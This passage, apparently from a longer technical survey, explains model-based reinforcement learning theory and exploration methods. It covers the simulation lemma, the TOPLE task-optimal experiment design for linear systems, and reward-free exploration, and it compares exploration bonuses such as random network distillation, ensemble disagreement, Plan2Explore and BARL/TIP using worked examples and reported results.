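Suppose each step's reward lies between 0 and 1 and the model has the rewards right. In each state, add up the absolute differences between the modelled and the true probabilities of the next states, and let $\epsilon$ be the largest such total. Let $V$ be a policy's expected discounted reward in the real environment and $\hat V$ its expected discounted reward in the model. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, give the lemma as

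$$|V-\hat V|\;\le\;\frac{\gamma\,\epsilon}{2(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. With $\gamma=0.99$, the most that any policy can earn is 100. A one-step error of 0.01 then gives a bound of 49.5, or nearly half of the largest possible value. Errors in the modelled rewards matter much less, as *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out. If the model misjudged every reward by 0.01, this would add only 1 to the bound.

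With a one-step error of 0.03, the bound is 148.5, which is useless because no policy can earn more than 100. Lobel and Parr trace this to the usual proof, which lets the model misplace another $\epsilon$ of probability at every step, even after it has misplaced all of it. They track the overlap between the true and the modelled distributions of states instead. The overlap shrinks by a factor of at most $1-\epsilon/2$ per step, which leads to a tighter bound:

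$$|V-\hat V|\;\le\;\frac{1}{1-\gamma}-\frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-\epsilon/2)}.$$

For errors of 0.01 and 0.03, this gives 33.1 and 59.8.

The error can be this large in the worst case. Suppose a robot never falls and earns 1 per step, so its policy is worth 100. Its model gives each step a 0.5% chance of a fall, after which the robot would earn nothing. The modelled probabilities of "upright" and "fallen" are each off by 0.5 percentage points, so $\epsilon$ is 0.01, and the policy's value in the model is only 66.9. An agent that picks the best policy for its model could lose up to twice the bound, because its errors about two policies can add up, as the errors about two actions did in Wen and colleagues' proof.

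But the actual error can be smaller than the upper bound. If the model is wrong by the same 0.5 percentage points about which side of the aisle the robot ends up on, and the two sides offer the same rewards from then on, the policy's value in the model is exactly right. It is also right if the model is wrong only about states that the policy never reaches. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) proves a version of the lemma that reflects this by replacing the largest error in any state with the average error over the states and actions that the policy encounters in the model.

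*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes from Lobel and Parr's result that better analysis of the lemma won't help much more, and that improvements must come from what the model learns to get right. The same reasoning applies to collecting data. An agent with limited time should reduce the errors that affect its decisions, but the lemma doesn't show which errors those are.

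### Which errors matter to a controller

Wagenmaker, Simchowitz and Jamieson (2021), in *Task-Optimal Exploration in Linear Dynamical Systems*, identify these errors exactly for one class of environments. In a linear dynamical system, the next state is

$$x_{t+1}=A x_t+B u_t+w_t.$$

The vector $x_t$ is the state (for example, the positions and speeds of a machine's parts), $u_t$ is the input that the learner chooses, and $w_t$ is random noise with variance $\sigma^2$. The learner doesn't know the matrices $A$ and $B$. It runs the system for $T$ steps, with a limit on the average energy (squared size) of its inputs, and then makes a decision. The learner is judged only on the quality of this decision, so poor performance during the $T$ steps doesn't count against it.

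The main example is the linear-quadratic regulator. The decision is a controller, a matrix $K$ that sets each input to $u_t=Kx_t$. Its cost is the long-run average of a quadratic penalty on large states and large inputs. The learner's excess risk is its controller's cost minus the best controller's cost.

After the run, the learner estimates $A$ and $B$ by least squares and uses the controller that would be best if the estimates were exact, a rule control theorists call certainty equivalence. Let $\theta$ contain the entries of $A$ and $B$, and let $e=\hat\theta-\theta$ be the error in the estimates. The excess risk is zero when $e$ is zero and can't be negative, so its slope at that point is zero. For small errors, it is therefore approximately proportional to $e^\top\mathcal{H}e$, where $\mathcal{H}$ is the matrix of the excess risk's second derivatives at $e=0$. Wagenmaker and colleagues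 call $\mathcal{H}$ the model-task Hessian.

This matrix is a product of two effects: how far the best decision moves when a parameter changes, and how steeply the cost rises as the decision moves away from the best one. A parameter has no weight in $\mathcal{H}$ if it doesn't affect the best decision, or if the resulting changes in the decision don't raise the cost.

For example, suppose a cart has to travel exactly one metre east and one metre north. Its east motor moves it 0.1 metres per unit of input and its north motor moves it 1 metre per unit, but the learner has to estimate both figures. If a motor's true figure is $b$ and the estimate is $\hat b$, the learner applies an input of $1/\hat b$ and the cart travels $b/\hat b$ metres. The squared miss is

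$$\Big(\frac{b}{\hat b}-1\Big)^2\approx\frac{(\hat b-b)^2}{b^2}.$$

An error of 0.01 in the estimate makes the cart miss by about 10 centimetres to the east but only 1 centimetre to the north. The task weights, $1/b^2$, are 100 for the east motor and 1 for the north motor.

The test run determines how large the errors are likely to be. Its data covariance is

$$\Gamma=\frac1T\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}v_tv_t^\top\Big],\qquad v_t=\begin{pmatrix}x_t\\u_t\end{pmatrix}.$$

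An entry on the diagonal of $\Gamma$ is large if the run often made that part of the state or input large, which makes its effects easier to see through the noise. The errors in the least-squares estimates have a covariance of about $\sigma^2\Gamma^{-1}/T$, so the expected excess risk is proportional to

$$\frac{\sigma^2\,\mathrm{tr}(\mathcal{H}\,\Gamma^{-1})}{T},$$

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. (For $A$ and $B$ with several rows, $\Gamma$ stands for one copy of the covariance per row.) If both matrices are diagonal, this is each parameter's task weight divided by the amount of data about it, added up over the parameters.

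### Splitting a data budget

Suppose the learner can split a data budget $B$ between the cart's two motors, and the average squared error for motor $i$ is $1/B_i$ when it gets $B_i$ of the budget. The risk is then $100/B_1+1/B_2$. An equal split has a risk of $200/B+2/B=202/B$. The best split is 10 to 1, with a risk of $110/B+11/B=121/B$, which is 40% lower than the equal split's.

The best split is proportional to the square roots of the weights. If the learner split its budget 100 to 1, in proportion to the weights themselves, the risk would be $202/B$ again, because the north motor would get too little data.

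The saving depends on how uneven the weights are. With equal weights, an even split is best. If only one of $d$ parameters matters, the learner should spend its whole budget on that one, and an even split has $d$ times the risk. In this simplified setting, an even split never has more than $d$ times the risk of the best split.

The cart starts over on each trial, so its earlier inputs don't affect the next result. Wagenmaker and colleagues point out that without dynamics ($A=0$), their problem reduces to classical linear experiment design. Active learning with a linear model also fits this special case. One of their losses is the log loss averaged over a fixed reference distribution of inputs, which plays the same role as the target input distribution. $\mathcal{H}$ then gives the most weight to the parameters that affect predictions on those inputs.

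When the system has dynamics, the weights depend on the controller that the learner will use later. The learner can also no longer split its data freely, because it chooses only the inputs, and the states follow from them.

For example, suppose a single state variable keeps 99% of its value at each step and adds the input. If the inputs are independent random numbers, the average squared state is about 50 times the average squared input. If they follow a slow wave with a period of about 630 steps, the ratio is about 5,000, so the same input energy provides far more information about how the state persists. A constant input would raise the ratio to 10,000, but the state would settle at 100 times the input, and the learner couldn't separate their effects. The learner can separate them with the wave because the state lags behind the input.

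### TOPLE

The best test run depends on $A$ and $B$, which are what the learner is trying to find out. Even for the cart, the learner can't calculate the weights of 100 and 1 without knowing the motors. Wagenmaker and colleagues get around this with an algorithm called TOPLE (task-optimal experiment design), which improves its test inputs as it learns:

1. The learner applies random inputs of equal strength in every direction for a short first period.
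2. It estimates $A$ and $B$ by least squares from all the data so far.
3. It treats the estimates as correct, computes $\mathcal{H}$ from them, and searches for the repeating pattern of inputs that would make $\mathrm{tr}(\mathcal{H}\Gamma^{-1})$ smallest within the energy limit.
4. It applies this pattern for twice as long as the previous period, with some random noise added so that no direction goes unexplored.
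5. It goes back to step 2. When the time runs out, it computes the best controller for its final estimates.

Each period is twice as long as the one before, so the last takes up about half of the run, and the poor designs of the early periods do limited harm. Wagenmaker and colleagues rewrite the search in step 3 as a convex problem, which gradient descent can solve because it has no false minima. They also prove that inputs that react to the state at every step could reduce the risk by at most a constant factor compared with repeating patterns planned in advance.

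Two pairs of bounds support the method. The first concerns the use of the data. For any reasonably regular test run, certainty equivalence has an excess risk of at most a constant times $\sigma^2\,\mathrm{tr}(\mathcal{H}\Gamma^{-1})/T$, up to a logarithm and terms that shrink faster. No other way of turning the same data into a decision can guarantee a risk that shrinks faster than this on every system close to the true one. (The bound has to cover nearby systems because a learner that always gave the best controller for one particular system would have no risk on that system.)

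So after the run, the learner can ignore how uncertain its estimates are, because a small error in one direction raises the controller's loss about as much as the same error in the other. The traveller at the bridge had to take a 5% chance of collapse into account because they stood to lose 100 if the bridge collapsed and to gain only a little if it held. For the learner, uncertainty matters only in deciding what to test.

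The second pair of bounds covers the choice of test run. TOPLE's risk is at most a constant times the lowest value of $\sigma^2\,\mathrm{tr}(\mathcal{H}\Gamma^{-1})/T$ that any test run with the same energy can achieve, again up to a logarithm and smaller terms. No combination of test run and decision rule can beat this by more than a constant factor on all nearby systems.

However, the upper bound in the formal statements has a factor of 480 and the lower bound a factor of 1/64, so the constants differ by a factor of about 30,000, even without the logarithm. The theorems therefore show how the best possible risk depends on the task, the system and the length of the run, but not that TOPLE comes within a factor of two of that risk, or that the theorems apply to runs of practical length.

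### Two systems where general exploration does badly

Wagenmaker and colleagues compare TOPLE with three other ways of exploring systems with $d$ state variables. The first minimises the total squared error in $A$ and $B$, and the second minimises the error in the worst direction. Neither method depends on the task. The third uses random noise whose strength in each direction is tuned to the task.

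The results depend on $\rho$, the spectral radius of $A$, which measures how slowly disturbances die away. At $\rho=0.99$, a disturbance takes about 69 steps to halve. The table shows how each method's risk grows with $d$ and $\rho$, leaving out constants and a common factor for noise, energy and time.

| Exploration | One variable persists | One variable is costly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TOPLE | $\frac{d^2}{(1-\rho)^2}$ | $\frac{1}{(1-\rho)^4}$ |
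| Lowest total error | $\frac{d^2}{(1-\rho)^2}+\frac{d}{(1-\rho)^{5/2}}$ | $\frac{d}{(1-\rho)^4}$ |
| Lowest worst-direction error | $\frac{d^2}{(1-\rho)^2}+\frac{d}{(1-\rho)^3}$ | $\frac{d}{(1-\rho)^4}$ |
| Tuned random noise | $\frac{1}{(1-\rho)^3}+\frac{d^4}{1-\rho}$ | $\frac{d^2}{(1-\rho)^4}$ |

In the first system, one state variable keeps a fraction $\rho$ of its value at each step and the others keep nothing. The persistent variable responds strongly to inputs, so its parameters are easy to learn, and the two general methods put most of their energy into the other variables. But the persistent variable causes most of the cost for the same reason, so the task requires learning its parameters more precisely than the rest.

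The gap between the methods has no upper limit. Each time $1-\rho$ shrinks tenfold, with $d$ fixed, TOPLE's risk grows by a factor of 100. The risk eventually grows by a factor of about 316 for the method with the lowest total error and 1,000 for the other two. An even split of the cart's budget could never do this badly, but the general methods don't split their energy evenly. With five variables and $\rho=0.99$, according to the formulas in the proof, they would give the persistent variable only about 2% or 0.2% of their energy, depending on the method and ignoring constants, compared with 20% under an even split.

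In the second system, all the variables behave alike but one has a much higher cost. Here the general methods do spread their energy evenly, and their risk is $d$ times TOPLE's, as it was when only one of $d$ parameters mattered. The proof also contains smaller terms, omitted from the table, that reduce TOPLE's advantage when $d$ is large. With 20 variables and $\rho=0.99$, the advantage would be closer to a factor of 5 than 20 if all the hidden constants were equal.

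Wagenmaker and colleagues chose the systems and costs in both results to bring out the difference between exploration tailored to the task and exploration that ignores it. The results prove that ignoring the task can be very wasteful, but not that it usually is.

The researchers also simulated both systems for 60,000 steps per run and averaged each result over at least 50 runs. TOPLE led to better controllers than the other methods, and its advantage grew with $\rho$ and $d$ roughly as the theory predicts. The comparison favoured the other methods, because the researchers calculated those methods' inputs from the true $A$ and $B$, while TOPLE had to estimate $A$ and $B$.

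A third simulation is better evidence that the advantage isn't limited to special cases. It used five-variable systems in which each variable feeds into the next, with randomly generated costs and input effects. TOPLE again did best on average over 15 such systems, with 15 runs on each. The paper presents these results as plots, which show the ranking more clearly than the size of TOPLE's advantage. All of the simulated systems were linear, as the theory assumes.

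### Low regret and learning

In these experiments, the agent tests first and performs later. Many agents have to do both at once, and researchers then judge them by their regret, which here means the extra cost over the whole run. An agent with low regret has not necessarily learned the best controller.

Wagenmaker and colleagues prove that an agent with low regret learns surprisingly little. If its regret over $T$ steps is at most $R$, the controller it can compute from its data has an excess risk of at least the order of $1/R$. This holds for most systems of interest and for any $R$ between about $\sqrt T$ and $T$. The lowest achievable regret grows as $\sqrt T$, so an agent that achieves it has an excess risk of at least the order of $1/\sqrt T$. A test run with TOPLE gives a controller with an excess risk of the order of $1/T$. After 10,000 steps, these rates are 0.01 and 0.0001, ignoring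 constants.

The reason is that a good controller ties the input to the state. Suppose a system with one state variable has $a=0.9$ and $b=1$, and each step costs $x^2+1.25u^2$. The best controller is $u=-0.5x$. While the agent uses it, the state follows

$$x_{t+1}=(0.9-0.5)\,x_t+w_t=0.4\,x_t+w_t.$$

A system with $a=0.65$ and $b=0.5$ would produce exactly the same data under this controller, because $0.65-0.25$ is also 0.4. But the best controller for that system is about $u=-0.3x$. So the agent has no evidence that it is acting optimally, even though it is. To find out, it would have to try inputs other than $-0.5x$, and each of these adds to its regret.

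The result applies to optimistic methods, which act as if the most favourable plausible environment were the real one. These methods achieve low regret, which is what they are designed for. A doctor treating patients during a trial should care about regret, while an engineer testing a machine on a bench before selling it should care about how well the final controller performs. These two goals need different data even when the unknown system and the cost function are the same.

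### Nonlinear systems

Few real machines are linear, but some of the theory carries over to nonlinear dynamics if the unknown parameters only multiply known functions of the state and input. Air resistance has this form if it equals an unknown constant times the square of the speed. Wagenmaker and colleagues note that their bounds on certainty equivalence can extend to such systems if the task's cost function is smooth enough. Designing the test run is harder, because the best inputs may take too much computation to find, and a small error in the estimated parameters may completely change which inputs are best.

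*Optimal Exploration for Model-Based RL in Nonlinear Systems* (Wagenmaker, 2023) shows that minimising the controller's loss again comes down to estimating the parameters with task-dependent weights, and gives an algorithm that explores to reduce this weighted error. A lower bound shows that the algorithm learns at close to the best possible rate for each system. The method also worked well in experiments on realistic nonlinear robotic systems.

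Lee, Ziemann and colleagues (2024), in *Active Learning for Control-Oriented Identification of Nonlinear Systems*, went on to study models in which the parameters themselves enter nonlinearly, such as a force that varies as the sine of an angle plus an unknown offset. They gave the first finite-data analysis of an active learning algorithm for a general class of such systems. In certain settings, the algorithm reaches the optimal rate up to logarithmic factors, and in simulations it did better than exploration that ignores the control task.

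These extensions show that the dependence on the task doesn't come from linearity. For nonlinear parameters, though, the best rate is guaranteed only in some settings.

### When the task comes later

All of these methods compute $\mathcal{H}$ from a known task, but sometimes nobody knows the task during exploration. For example, a company might map a warehouse before deciding what its robots will carry.

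In the budget example, suppose the task will depend on only one of the $d$ parameters, with a weight of 1, and the learner does not know which. An even split guarantees a risk of $d/B$ whichever parameter it is. Any other split gives some parameter fewer than $B/d$ samples, so its risk is higher if the task depends on that parameter. The even split therefore has the lowest worst-case risk, although it wasted most of its data when the task was known.

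Suppose the learner has partial knowledge of the task and knows that the first of two parameters will matter with a probability of 90%. The lowest average risk is then $1.6/B$, from splitting the budget 3 to 1 in favor of the first parameter, compared with $2/B$ for an even split. Putting the whole budget into the first parameter would leave the learner with no data on the parameter that matters in the other 10% of cases.

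*Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (2020), by Jin and colleagues, proves a guarantee for unknown tasks in environments with a finite number of states. In the first phase, the agent explores without any reward. In the second, someone supplies reward functions, and the agent has to compute a good policy for each one from the data it already has. With $S$ states, $A$ actions and episodes of $L$ steps, the agent needs at most about

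$$\frac{L^5S^2A}{\epsilon^2}$$

episodes of exploration, ignoring constants, logarithms and lower-order terms. With high probability, it can then find a policy within $\epsilon$ of the best for any number of reward functions, even if someone chooses them after seeing how it did on earlier ones.

The agent doesn't have to learn every state equally well. If no policy can reach a state more than once in a million episodes, then a reward there adds almost nothing to any policy's value. The aim is therefore to cover the states that some policy can reach. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reward-free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes how the algorithm places an artificial reward on one state at a time and uses an existing low-regret method to visit that state as often as possible. Running a low-regret method on a single task yields too little information about that task's best policy, but running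 it on a series of artificial tasks can still take the agent to all the states it needs to cover.

Broad coverage takes many episodes. For 100 states, 4 actions, 10 steps and $\epsilon=0.1$, the formula gives 400 billion. As with the simulation lemma, this is an upper bound, and many environments may need far fewer. Later algorithms reduced the factor of $L^5$ to $L^3$, according to *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play under Adaptivity Constraints* (2024). This would lower the figure to 4 billion, with the factor of $S^2$ unchanged.

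That factor shrinks if the agent must prepare for only a limited number of tasks. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reward-free Reinforcement Learning* cites an algorithm for $N$ reward functions whose bound grows with $S\log N$ instead of $S^2$. With 1,000 states and a million possible tasks, $S\log N$ is about 14,000, while $S^2$ is a million. Preparing for even a long list of tasks can therefore take much less exploration than preparing for every conceivable one.

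### What the proofs assume

The results on linear systems require the system to be stable, which means that disturbances die away when there is no input. For unstable systems, Wagenmaker and colleagues suggest either restarting the system often or keeping a known stabilising controller running and adding the learner's test inputs to the controller's output.

A test run can do harm even when the system is stable. The slow wave was informative because it made the state large, which a machine's operator may have to avoid. Wagenmaker and colleagues propose counting the size of the state toward the energy budget, but then a large state only uses up more of the budget, whereas a safety limit would rule it out.

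The loss also has to be smooth, so that small errors in the estimates change the decision and the resulting loss only slightly. The warehouse robot's choice between two speeds breaks this condition, because it changes only when the estimated risk of a fall crosses the robot's limit. Away from the limit, the second derivative is zero, so the risk has no weight in $\mathcal{H}$, even though a large error could lead to the unsafe speed.

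Finally, the proofs assume that the learner knows the right class of models. TOPLE calculates from its model which parameters matter, so if the model leaves out friction, $\mathcal{H}$ has no entry for friction and the algorithm won't design a test for it. Reward-free exploration assumes less about the dynamics, but it needs a set of states small enough to visit one by one. A robot that uses a camera and a neural network model meets neither condition, so the evidence for task-directed exploration there has to come from experiments.

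## Exploration experiments in simulated environments and on robots

An agent that learns from camera images can't calculate how much each parameter of its model matters, although TOPLE can do this for a linear system. Researchers usually give such an agent an exploration bonus instead, an extra reward for reaching situations that seem worth learning about, which the agent tries to maximize. Experiments differ mainly in what the bonus measures. A badly chosen bonus can lead an agent to spend all its time on something it will never learn to predict.

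### Prediction error and the noisy TV

The simplest bonus is the error of the agent's own predictions. The agent predicts its next observation, acts, and compares the prediction with what it then observes. Researchers often call this bonus curiosity. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, list four possible causes of a large error:

1. The agent has seen few similar examples.
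2. The outcome is partly random.
3. The model lacks some necessary information or is too simple to represent the true rule.
4. Training has failed to find the best version of the model.

Prediction error is a good guide to exploration only when it comes from a shortage of examples, because the other three kinds of error can persist however much data the agent collects. Suppose a robot finds a TV that shows random static. It can't predict the next image, so it earns a large bonus at every step. It has no reason to leave and may never see the rest of the building. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem, and a coin that the robot can flip would have the same effect. Uncertainty sampling has a similar weakness with blurred scans, but it stops wasting labels on them when the labelling budget runs out.

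Burda and colleagues avoid randomness in the outcome by changing what the agent predicts. One neural network, with random weights that never change, turns each image into a list of numbers. A second network sees the same image and learns to predict those numbers. The numbers depend only on the image, and the second network can represent them exactly if both networks have the same design. Its error is therefore high mainly for images unlike those in its training data. But the error only measures how unfamiliar an image is, and the agent may learn nothing about the effects of its actions from an unfamiliar image.

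They tested the method on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari video game in which rewards can be hundreds of steps apart. With both the bonus and the game's points, their best agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms on the first level. An agent that received only the bonus consistently found more than half of them. Seeking novelty works well in this game because the player has to reach new rooms to score. Most of the experiments used 1.97 billion frames, about a year of play at the console's 60 frames per second.

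### Disagreement between models

Another way to deal with noise is to train several models of the dynamics and reward the agent for going where their predictions differ. Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019), in *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*, took this idea from active learning. They train five models from different random starting points, each on a different random sample of the agent's data. The bonus for taking action $a$ in state $x$ is the variance of the models' predictions,

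$$r(x,a)=\mathbb{E}_{\theta}\Big[\big\|f_\theta(x,a)-\mathbb{E}_{\theta}[f_\theta(x,a)]\big\|^2\Big],$$

where $f_\theta(x,a)$ is the next state that the model with parameters $\theta$ predicts.

Suppose a robot has a single sensor and has never entered a corridor where the reading is always 8. Its five models predict readings of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 there, so their average squared error is 12 and their variance is 8. In front of the TV, the reading is 0 or 10 at random. After enough time there, all five models predict the average, 5, so their variance is 0, but their squared error stays at 25. An agent with the prediction-error bonus prefers the TV, while one with the disagreement bonus enters the corridor. Once its models have learned the corridor's reading, the disagreement bonus disappears there too.

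Pathak and colleagues first tested this with images of handwritten digits. An image of a 0 always led to another 0, and an image of a 1 led to a random digit from 2 to 9. After enough examples, disagreement fell almost to zero for both, but prediction error stayed higher for the 1s. They then built a simulated maze with a reward at one location. In one version, the agent could switch a TV on the wall to random pictures. The disagreement and prediction-error bonuses worked about equally well without the TV, but the disagreement bonus worked better with it.

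Disagreement also did better than earlier methods on Atari games that randomly repeated the agent's previous action half the time. A version that used dropout instead of separate networks did worse. This fits the Neural Testbed results, in which dropout's joint predictions were hardly better than a single network's.

However, an agent's models can disagree about things that are irrelevant to its task. Suppose the delivery robot finds a storeroom containing hundreds of unfamiliar boxes. It can learn how each box slides when pushed, so its models will disagree until it has pushed enough of them, but learning this won't help it cross the warehouse floor. BALD similarly wastes a label on the dog's scan because it selects for disagreement regardless of relevance.

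### Planning to reach unfamiliar situations

An agent can calculate disagreement before it acts, because the formula doesn't contain the next observation. Prediction error is available only afterwards, when the situation is already less new. Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues (2020), in *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models*, use this to plan several steps ahead. Their agent, Plan2Explore, learns a world model, which compresses camera images into a compact state and predicts how that state will change. It repeats three steps:

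1. It trains the world model and five small one-step models on all its data.
2. It trains an exploration policy on imagined futures from the world model, with the disagreement of the five models as the reward.
3. It follows this policy in the environment and adds the new data.

Sekar and colleagues show that this bonus approximates the BALD score, with the features of the next image in place of a label. Each small model predicts an average outcome with the same fixed amount of noise, so the entropy that BALD subtracts is constant. The agent therefore only has to maximise the entropy of the combined prediction, which grows as the models' averages differ more. Sekar and colleagues approximate this entropy with the variance of the averages.

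With fixed noise, the agent can learn only about average outcomes. Suppose a robot stops after one metre on average on two floors, but on one of them it occasionally skids for five metres. Once the models have learned both averages, their predictions agree, and the agent gets no bonus for finding out how often the robot skids.

### A robot arm and three objects

Pathak and colleagues also tested their method on a real robot arm facing a table with three objects. Each action specified where to reach, at what angle, and whether to push or grasp, for a total of about 1.6 million possible actions. The arm received no reward for touching anything. After it had taken 700 actions, the researchers tested it on new objects. It touched an object in about 67% of the 80 test actions, compared with 17% for random actions and 1% for a curiosity policy.

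This shows that exploration by disagreement can work on a physical machine with fewer than a thousand actions. But the comparison with curiosity changes both the bonus and the training method. The disagreement policy improved by following the gradient of its bonus directly, while the curiosity policy learned by trial and error. In a simulation of the arm, the direct method was about ten times faster than the trial-and-error algorithm when both used the disagreement bonus. So part of the gap between 67% and 1% probably comes from the training method.

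The experiment also measured contact with objects rather than success at a task. Each action was a separate push or grasp, so the arm had little need to plan a sequence of actions to reach an informative situation. This made its problem closer to pool-based active learning than to navigation.

### Carrying uncertainty back from later states

An agent with a known task can ask how uncertain it is about the reward that will follow an action. O'Donoghue, Osband and colleagues (2017), in *The Uncertainty Bellman Equation and Exploration*, measure this by the variance of the agent's belief about the action's value, meaning the total reward it expects to collect from that action onwards. They bound this variance with an equation that works backwards through time:

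$$u(s,a)=\nu(s,a)+\sum_{s',a'}\pi(a'\mid s')\,\bar P(s'\mid s,a)\,u(s',a').$$

Here $\nu$ is the local uncertainty, which comes from having too little data about the action's immediate reward and next state. $\bar P$ is the average probability of the next state under the agent's belief, and $\pi$ is the policy.

Suppose a robot goes from its dock to an aisle and then to a shelf, where the run ends. It knows the route, but its beliefs about the rewards at the dock, aisle and shelf are independent, with variances of 0, 1 and 9, respectively.

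| State | Local uncertainty | Uncertainty about value | Sum of standard deviations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shelf | 9 | 9 | 3 |
| Aisle | 1 | 1 + 9 = 10 | 4 |
| Dock | 0 | 0 + 10 = 10 | 4 |

The dock's reward is fully known, so a purely local bonus there would be zero. But the equation assigns the dock an uncertainty of 10, because the robot reaches the shelf when it leaves the dock.

Many optimistic methods give each step a bonus proportional to its standard deviation and add up the bonuses, which overstates the uncertainty of long routes. At the dock, the standard deviations sum to 4, but the standard deviation of the value is $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.2. O'Donoghue and colleagues compare a single-step option with a ten-step route whose total value is equally uncertain. Adding standard deviations makes the route's bonus 3.2 times too large, and the agent has to try the route ten times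 as often as the single step before the two bonuses are equal. In simulations where the single step was better, an agent using the equation discovered this much sooner.

They prove that if the policy is fixed, the rewards are bounded and the agent never returns to a state during a run, $u$ is never smaller than the true variance, though it can be larger. If the robot reaches the shelf from the aisle only half of the time and otherwise earns nothing more, the equation gives the aisle an uncertainty of 1 + 0.5 × 9 = 5.5. The aisle's value is its own reward plus half of the shelf's value, so the true variance is 1 + 0.25 × 9 = 3.25.

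The local uncertainty doesn't fully reflect the task either. When the dynamics are unknown, it multiplies the uncertainty about the next state by the square of the largest possible value. A robot that doesn't know which side of the aisle it will end up on therefore has a high local uncertainty, even if both sides lead to the same reward.

O'Donoghue and colleagues adapted the equation to DQN, a standard neural-network method for Atari games. Their agent adds a random number, scaled by $\sqrt{u}$, to each action's estimated value and takes the action with the highest total. They call this version a heuristic because it breaks several of the theorem's assumptions. For example, the policy keeps changing and the games can return to earlier states.

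| Method | Median score (human = 100%) | Games above human level, out of 57 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DQN with occasional random actions | 79% | 21 |
| DQN with a bonus added at each step | 77% | 24 |
| Uncertainty carried back 1 step per update | 95% | 26 |
| Uncertainty carried back 150 steps per update | 126% | 35 |

The two versions with the equation differ only in how quickly uncertainty about later states reaches earlier ones, and the faster one did much better by these measures. Its mean score was lower than ordinary DQN's (440% against 689%), but a single game with extreme scores strongly affects the means.

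At every step, the agent draws new random numbers, separately for each action. Suppose a shelf is ten junctions away, and at each junction the way to the shelf and a familiar alternative look equally good on average. The agent chooses the way to the shelf half the time at each junction, so it reaches the shelf in 1 run in 1,024. Under full Thompson sampling, it would keep one imagined environment for the whole run and go straight to the shelf in about half of its runs.

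### Information about the best path

An agent could also try to learn which path its best policy would follow. Mehta, Paria and colleagues (2021) developed an acquisition function for this in *An Experimental Design Perspective on Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. The agent may query any state and action, as in Ross and Bagnell's generative model, but each query takes a lot of computation. They had in mind simulators such as those for nuclear fusion, where simulating 200 milliseconds of plasma can take an hour.

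They considered seeking information about the optimal policy, but a policy includes an action for every state, even those the agent will never visit. They chose the optimal trajectory $\tau^*$ instead, which is the sequence of states that the best policy passes through. If $D$ is the data so far and $s'$ is the state that follows a query $(s,a)$, the score is

$$\mathrm{EIG}_{\tau^*}(s,a)=H[\tau^*\mid D]-\mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[H[\tau^*\mid D,(s,a,s')]\Big].$$

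Calculating this directly would mean planning again for every possible result of every query. But mutual information is symmetric, so the query reveals as much about the trajectory as the trajectory would reveal about the query's result:

$$\mathrm{EIG}_{\tau^*}(s,a)=H[s'\mid s,a,D]-\mathbb{E}_{\tau^*}\Big[H[s'\mid s,a,D,\tau^*]\Big].$$

The agent can estimate the second form with a Gaussian process model of the dynamics:

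1. It samples several possible versions of the dynamics from its belief.
2. It plans in each version as if that version were true and records the resulting trajectory.
3. For each trajectory, it adds the states and transitions to its data as if it had observed them, and calculates how uncertain the query's result would still be.
4. It subtracts the average of these remaining entropies from the current entropy.

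When the predictions are Gaussian, reducing the variance from $v_0$ to $v_1$ gains $\tfrac12\log_2(v_0/v_1)$ bits of information. Suppose the result of a query near the likely path has a variance of 4, and knowing the path would lower this to 1. The query then scores 1 bit. The result of a query in a distant corner has a variance of 16, but knowing the path would not change it, so that query scores 0. An agent designed to learn the dynamics everywhere would query the corner first because the variance is higher there.

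The score resembles EPIG, with the states on the best path as the target inputs. Unlike in EPIG, the agent doesn't know these states in advance, so its target changes as it learns.

Mehta and colleagues named the method BARL, for Bayesian active reinforcement learning. They compared it with an agent that queries wherever its model is most uncertain and with a greedy agent that attempts the task and learns from the results. All three used a Gaussian process. The table gives the median number of samples, over five runs, that each agent needed to perform as well as a planner that knew the true dynamics.

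| Task | BARL | Learn the dynamics everywhere | Greedy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cross a narrow path between pools of lava | 11 | 41 | 41 |
| Swing up a pendulum | 16 | 46 | 46 |
| Swing up a pole on a cart | 91 | 121 | 161 |
| Keep plasma pressure steady | 96 | Not solved | 36 |
| Move a two-jointed arm to a target | 251 | Not solved | 751 |

Learning the dynamics everywhere was slower on the first three tasks and failed on the last two. Mehta and colleagues attribute the failures to the arm's larger state space and the plasma's less smooth dynamics, which make it harder to learn the whole system. But on the plasma task, the greedy agent needed far fewer samples than BARL. An agent that attempts a task visits states near those it will need, which may be enough when its first attempts are roughly right.

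### Planning a whole test run

On a real machine, the agent can't choose its starting state for each query and has to travel to informative states. *Exploration via Planning for Information about the Optimal Trajectory* (Mehta, Char and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to this case. Its algorithm, Trajectory Information Planning (TIP), searches for the sequence of actions whose results would together reveal the most about the best path. It takes the first action, updates its model and plans again. After exploring, it switches to planning for reward.

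Like BatchBALD, TIP avoids counting the same information twice. A version that scored each state on a planned run separately and added up the scores needed more samples than TIP on all five tasks, for example 76 instead of 46 on the plasma-pressure task.

The most useful comparison is between three agents with the same Gaussian process model and the same planning algorithm, which differ only in what they plan for. (The tasks are similar to those in the earlier experiments but not all identical.)

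| Task | TIP | Learn the dynamics | Greedy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pendulum | 21 | 36 | 46 |
| Pole on a cart | 131 | 161 | 201 |
| Plasma pressure | 46 | 276 | 76 |
| Plasma pressure and rotation | 201 | More than 500 | More than 500 |
| Two-jointed arm | 251 | More than 1,000 | 751 |

The agent that explored to learn the dynamics needed 1.2 times as many samples as TIP on the cart task and 6 times as many on the plasma-pressure task. It also did worse than the greedy agent on the plasma-pressure and arm tasks. So an agent can collect better data by attempting the task than by exploring without regard to it.

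An agent that could query any state to learn the dynamics needed 121 samples on the cart task, slightly fewer than TIP, perhaps because it didn't have to travel to the states it queried. But TIP did better than BARL on both plasma tasks, even though BARL could also query any state. Mehta and colleagues suggest that BARL searched less thoroughly for its best query because it only compared randomly chosen points.

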